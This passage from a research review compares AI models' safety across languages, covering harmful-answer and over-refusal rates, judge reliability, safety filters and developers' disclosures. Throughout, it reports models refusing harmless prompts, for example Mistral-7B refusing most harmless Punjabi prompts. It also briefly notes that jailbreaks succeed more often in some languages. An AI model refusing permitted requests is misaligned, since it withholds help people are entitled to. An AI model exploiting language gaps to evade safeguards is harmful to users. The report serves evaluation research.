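| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Mistral-7B refused more often than any other model but also gave the second-highest share of unsafe answers, so its refusals did little to make it safe. It refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Qwen1.5-7B refused 33.6% of those in Hindi. These two small, weak models, both from around the start of 2024, account for nine of the ten highest refusal rates on harmless prompts. Llama 4 accounts for the other, with a rate of 23.2% in Telugu.

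Under the judge's instructions, the "unsafe" category also includes factually wrong answers, so Qwen1.5-7B's 49.5% may consist largely of ordinary mistakes by a model with poor Odia and Malayalam. The researchers also cut off every answer at 200 tokens. Text in many South Asian scripts takes more tokens than the same text in English, so the limit would leave more of these answers incomplete. In one published sample, the judge labelled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete.

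Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict standard, because even if each answer independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 14% of the time. Some mismatches must also come from the judge, whose agreement with human raters was good but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

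### Human raters in ten languages

Model judges are less of a problem when people also read the answers, as they did in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Raters decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and did not enable harm.

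One model averaged 85.1% acceptable answers and the other 73.7%, but the report does not identify which model got which score. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though every language was within about 10–15% of the English result. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

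The human ratings can also be used to check the model judge. Its verdicts differed from the raters' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, and on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then provided harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer. This weakness makes models look safer than they are, by a different amount in each language. The Japanese disagreement rate is larger than most of the gaps between languages that such tests are meant to measure.

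Refusals are also worded differently across languages. Raters noticed that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes steered the user toward a legal alternative without explicitly refusing. Software that looks for standard refusal phrases would probably undercount refusals in these languages. Most refusals gave reasons or suggested alternatives, but the Farsi raters found this extra information less useful in Farsi than in English.

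Each language had only one main test run and a few raters, so small differences between languages may not be reliable. Vij and colleagues also did not report over-refusal separately, even though some prompts were harmless.

Some answers made no sense. One Telugu prompt was a question about whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The answer switched between Telugu and English and ended with the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. It revealed nothing private, but only because it didn't address the question. The institutes had to add a "not applicable" label for cases like this.

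### When a model fails to understand the prompt

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy estimated how often such failures are counted as safe. They gave ten models harmful requests in English, along with a web page on the subject in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and told them to answer in the page's language. They then used a model judge to sort a sample of the answers counted as not harmful into genuine refusals, which reject the task or offer a safe alternative; deflections, which blame the language; and unusable answers, which are generic, confused or incoherent. The judge also found that some of the sampled answers were at least partly harmful.

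| Models and answer language | Genuine refusal | Deflection | Unusable answer | Partly or fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, Chinese | 50.5% | 8.4% | 28.4% | 12.6% |
| Small open models, Hindi | 30.5% | 25.7% | 39.0% | 4.8% |
| Small open models, Igbo | 8.9% | 19.3% | 69.6% | 2.2% |
| Small open models, Swahili | 25.0% | 16.9% | 54.7% | 3.5% |
| Closed models, Chinese | 76.6% | 5.8% | 11.7% | 5.8% |
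| Closed models, Hindi | 77.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Closed models, Igbo | 81.3% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Closed models, Swahili | 90.9% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 3.0% |

The small models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, about the size of most models in the training experiments. In Igbo, fewer than one in ten of their apparently safe answers were real refusals, compared with most of those from the four closed models, which were made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

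A separate test suggests that poor comprehension is a large part of the problem. The researchers asked the models to summarise the goal of each harmful request in English. The small models could do this for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The larger and closed models managed 60.1% to 94.7%.

When the requests themselves were in these four languages, the small models seemed safer, with their average harmful-answer rate falling from 64.3% in English to 52.7%. But they still refused only about 25% of the time, while the estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Nawal and colleagues then separated the requests that the models had understood from the rest, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. For the requests the models understood, the harmful-answer rate was 67.9%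 in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. The apparent gain in safety came from the requests they misunderstood, for which the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages.

The exact shares are uncertain, because no human checked the judge's categories and a generic answer can be a deliberate way of withholding help. Nawal and colleagues first counted 79.2% of the small models' apparently safe answers in Igbo and Swahili as failures. When they stopped counting generic answers as failures, the share was still 62.5%, made up of deflections and unusable answers.

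Comprehension can also distort the comparison between training mixes. If a developer adds general data in Igbo, the model may start to understand harmful requests that it previously misunderstood. Its harmful-answer rate could then rise even if its safety training works as well as before. When the prompt is harmless, poor comprehension can look like over-refusal. Mistral-7B's refusals in Punjabi may come from excessive caution or from a poor understanding of the language, and these call for different training data. Asking the model to summarise each prompt, as Nawal and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two causes.

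## What developers disclose about safety data and refusals by language

Outside testers can only guess what safety data went into a model, but a few developers have described what they learned while adjusting that data. Meta gave an unusually detailed account when it released Llama 3 in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published many test results but very little about their training data.

### How Meta balanced the safety data for Llama 3

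Meta judged each mix by its violation rate and false refusal rate, which correspond to the harmful-answer rate and over-refusal. It used more than 4,000 test prompts per language. Native speakers wrote prompts in languages other than English, and Meta sometimes added translations of English prompts. Some prompts were harmful, and others were "borderline", meaning harmless but easy to mistake for harmful, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

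The training data contained the same two kinds of prompt, and Meta used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas. It found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. People working for outside vendors wrote most of the examples and made mistakes, especially where the safety policy was subtle.

Meta found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, and that the share of safety data in each language significantly affected safety. Some languages benefited from data in other languages, while others needed more of their own. Meta therefore kept adding harmful and borderline examples, rather than fixing the distribution in advance, and tracked how often the model gave unsafe answers and how often it refused harmless requests.

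This seems to conflict with the RefusEU experiments, in which English examples alone removed most harmful answers in 11 other languages. The difference may be that Meta had a harder goal. It also measured over-refusal, which the RefusEU experiments did not, so its model had to answer borderline prompts as well as refuse harmful ones. Doing both depends more on the details of a policy and on local context. It may also matter that the RefusEU models were only relearning to refuse.

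Meta compared many data mixes and found that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe. The larger model was also better at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones, so it balanced the two error rates better. Meta used different safety mixes for different model sizes. Most published experiments on safety share used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the shares that worked best there may be too high for a much larger model.

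For DPO, Meta again used both harmful and borderline prompts. Training worked particularly well when the two answers in a pair were nearly "orthogonal", meaning that their numerical representations had almost nothing in common. Two half-refusals, for example, teach the model little about which answer to prefer.

Meta did not disclose the shares of safety data it settled on, the number of examples per language, or which languages needed their own data, so another developer can copy the procedure but not the mix.

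### What a filter changes

Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A developer can use it to check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and block whatever it flags. Meta tested it with the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters). The table shows how much each rate changed relative to the same model without Llama Guard 3.

| Language | Harmful answers, checking answers only | Over-refusal, checking answers only | Harmful answers, checking both | Over-refusal, checking both |
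|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| Portuguese | −57% | +13% | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −50% | +10% | −60% | +27% |
| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
| Thai | −39% | +8% | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. An increase of 102% means that over-refusal in English roughly doubled, which could be from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, so the figures can't show which speakers met the most refusals. Suppose the model refused 3% of harmless prompts in English and 8% in Hindi before Meta added the filter. The rates would then rise to about 6% and 13%. English would have the larger relative increase, but Hindi would still have the higher refusal rate and the larger increase in percentage points.

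In English, checking only the answers achieved most of the reduction in harmful answers that came from checking both prompts and answers, with about a quarter of the increase in over-refusal. The likely reason is that a prompt filter relies only on the user's wording, so it blocks harmless questions that sound alarming. An answer filter can let those questions through if the model has answered them safely.

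The filter changes the balance between harmful answers and over-refusal without changing the training mix, and a developer can switch it on for only some categories of harm. Test results for a filtered system are therefore poor evidence about the model's safety data. If such a system rarely gives harmful answers in Thai, the model may have had good Thai safety data, or the filter may be catching the model's harmful answers.

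Meta compared its results, with and without the filter, with those of competitors' systems. Without the filter, the 405-billion-parameter model gave far fewer harmful answers than a competing open model but refused more harmless prompts. Meta did not name the competitors because its tests were private and outsiders could not reproduce the comparison.

### Anthropic's results in seven languages

In April 2026, Anthropic published results by language in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. This one also covers two older models. The harmful-answer rates below are 100% minus the card's "harmless response" rates.

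| Language | Harmful answers: Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Over-refusal: Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.36% | 2.00% | 1.63% | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| French | 2.22% | 1.71% | 0.84% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.61% |
| Russian | 2.03% | 1.96% | 0.80% | 0.05% | 0.27% | 0.40% |
| Chinese | 2.47% | 1.64% | 0.64% | 0.08% | 0.37% | 0.57% |
| Korean | 1.99% | 1.22% | 0.49% | 0.08% | 0.43% | 0.81% |
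| Arabic | 2.10% | 1.07% | 0.29% | 0.05% | 0.49% | 1.09% |
| Hindi | 1.94% | 0.68% | 0.41% | 0.06% | 0.83% | 1.11% |

All the rates are low. In the two older models, English had the most harmful answers and close to the fewest wrong refusals, while Arabic and Hindi had the fewest harmful answers and the most wrong refusals. This reverses the gap that Wang and colleagues found in 2023. Opus 4.6 refused about one in 90 harmless prompts in Hindi and one in 256 in English.

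Anthropic did not report margins of error for individual languages. The margin for Opus 4.6's overall over-refusal rate is 0.07 percentage points. If the prompts were split about evenly among the seven languages, the margin for each would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the gap between Hindi and English is unlikely to be due to chance.

The pattern suggests that these models were more cautious in Arabic and Hindi. A grader that often missed harm in Hindi could explain the low harmful-answer rate, but not the extra refusals. Translations that sound harsher than the English originals could explain both. The pattern had almost disappeared in Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the differences between languages as minimal, but doesn't explain in the card what changed.

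The choice of prompts can affect test results more than the language does. Mythos Preview gave harmful answers about three times as often as Opus 4.6 overall. Anthropic attributes nearly all of the difference to prompts about illegal and controlled substances, a new category in which Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The company also ran a more difficult set of tests, but only in English. Surprisingly, Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of the harmless prompts in that set, a tenth of its rate on the standard English prompts.

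Over-refusal rates this low also don't show how a model would handle matched harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues found much higher rates when they tested open models on such prompts, but the models were different, so the gap could come from the tests as much as from Anthropic's training.

### Pooled results and the effect of a system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports only combined rates for tests in the same seven languages. It gives these rates both for the model without added instructions, as it runs for developers who build on it directly, and for the model with the system prompt of the claude.ai chat service, a set of standing instructions that includes some about safety.

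| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Much like Llama Guard, the system prompt made every model give fewer harmful answers and refuse more harmless requests, with no change to its training. Fable 5.1's harmful-answer rate fell by a factor of 11, from the highest of the four models to nearly the lowest.

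The definition of harm also affects these figures. Fable 5.1 often refused a request about drugs, then gave practical advice on reducing the danger. In one case it would not name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of those it counted as harmful discouraged drug use. A developer with a more lenient view of harm reduction would report a lower rate of harmful answers for the same responses.

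Because the results are pooled, readers cannot check whether they are still similar across languages. A combined rate of 5.3% could mean 5.3% in every language, or 4% in six languages and 13% in the seventh. A gap that large seems unlikely given the April figures, but those figures come from other models.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down its main safety benchmarks by category of harm, not by language. The company tested Astra on difficult conversations based on real use, without the filters and other safeguards around the model. It reports that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones.

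That is evidence that a developer can improve both at once, as some of the training experiments also found. It doesn't show that speakers of every language benefited, and OpenAI doesn't say in that part of the card which languages the conversations were in. OpenAI also built the benchmark around cases its existing models handled badly, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

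### What remains secret about the training data

In these documents, developers disclose much less about training data than about test results. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the data for its Claude 5.5 models as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data. The descriptions omit the share of safety data and the distribution of languages. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the November system card and earlier summaries.

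The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the text as a "multilingual mixture" of more than 10 trillion tokens. The form offers only three size ranges, and OpenAI ticked the highest, which starts at 10 trillion. The figure covers all the training text, so it gives no information about the much smaller set of safety examples.

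Most of the training data mixes that outsiders can examine, such as MSafeTemp's, come from research groups. Results from these groups can therefore support conclusions about data that a system card cannot, although the groups' models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### The industry's advice on multilingual testing

The clearest industry statement about multilingual safety training comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its July 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, deals with tests of whether models help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The brief states that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and, when it does, covers only a handful of higher-resource ones. It cites no source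 for this and gives no figures for any company.

If the statement is accurate, the low harmful-answer rates in Arabic and Hindi may be due largely to cross-lingual transfer. But Anthropic may be an exception and have plenty of safety data in the languages it tests. The published results fit both explanations, and another developer would spend its data budget very differently depending on which one is correct.

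To make test results easier to interpret, the Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends reporting them separately by language and checking model judges against human judges in each language before relying on them. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure could come from the model, the filters around it or both. Anthropic's September card, published two months after the brief, reports separate results for the model and the product but combines results across languages. However, the brief's advice concerns weapons and cyberattacks, while the card's figures cover a much wider range of harms.

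In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum safety standard for lower-resource ones, since nobody can test thousands of languages in depth. It suggests broader coverage for jailbreaks because an attacker can pick whichever language works. The brief does not discuss over-refusal, so a developer could follow all of its advice and still not notice that a model had become safer in Swahili by refusing harmless questions.

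### What the companies' results can support

Anthropic's figures by language are good evidence that large safety gaps between English, Arabic and Hindi can be avoided, at least on direct requests. They provide little evidence about Igbo, Amharic or Swahili, which are not among the seven languages covered. Independent tests have found some of the worst failures in those three languages.

The figures can also be used to compare models in the same system card, since Anthropic ran the same tests on each. Comparing scores across cards is riskier. The company warns that older models' scores vary between cards because it keeps updating the tests. The Opus 5 rate in its September card, for instance, comes from the updated tests and may not match the rate it published when that model came out.

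Developers also use their tests to guide training. Anthropic says it added the prompts about illegal substances partly to drive improvements in later models. This is a sensible way to fix a weakness, but a later model's higher score may reflect work on that weakness more than a general gain in safety. Tests the developer has never seen can help check for this.

These results cannot show that a particular safety share or language distribution works. To show that, a developer would have to report how its results changed when it changed the mix, as Meta did in general terms. The developer could do this without releasing harmful prompts by publishing, for each language, the number of harmful and harmless safety examples and the model's unfiltered results.
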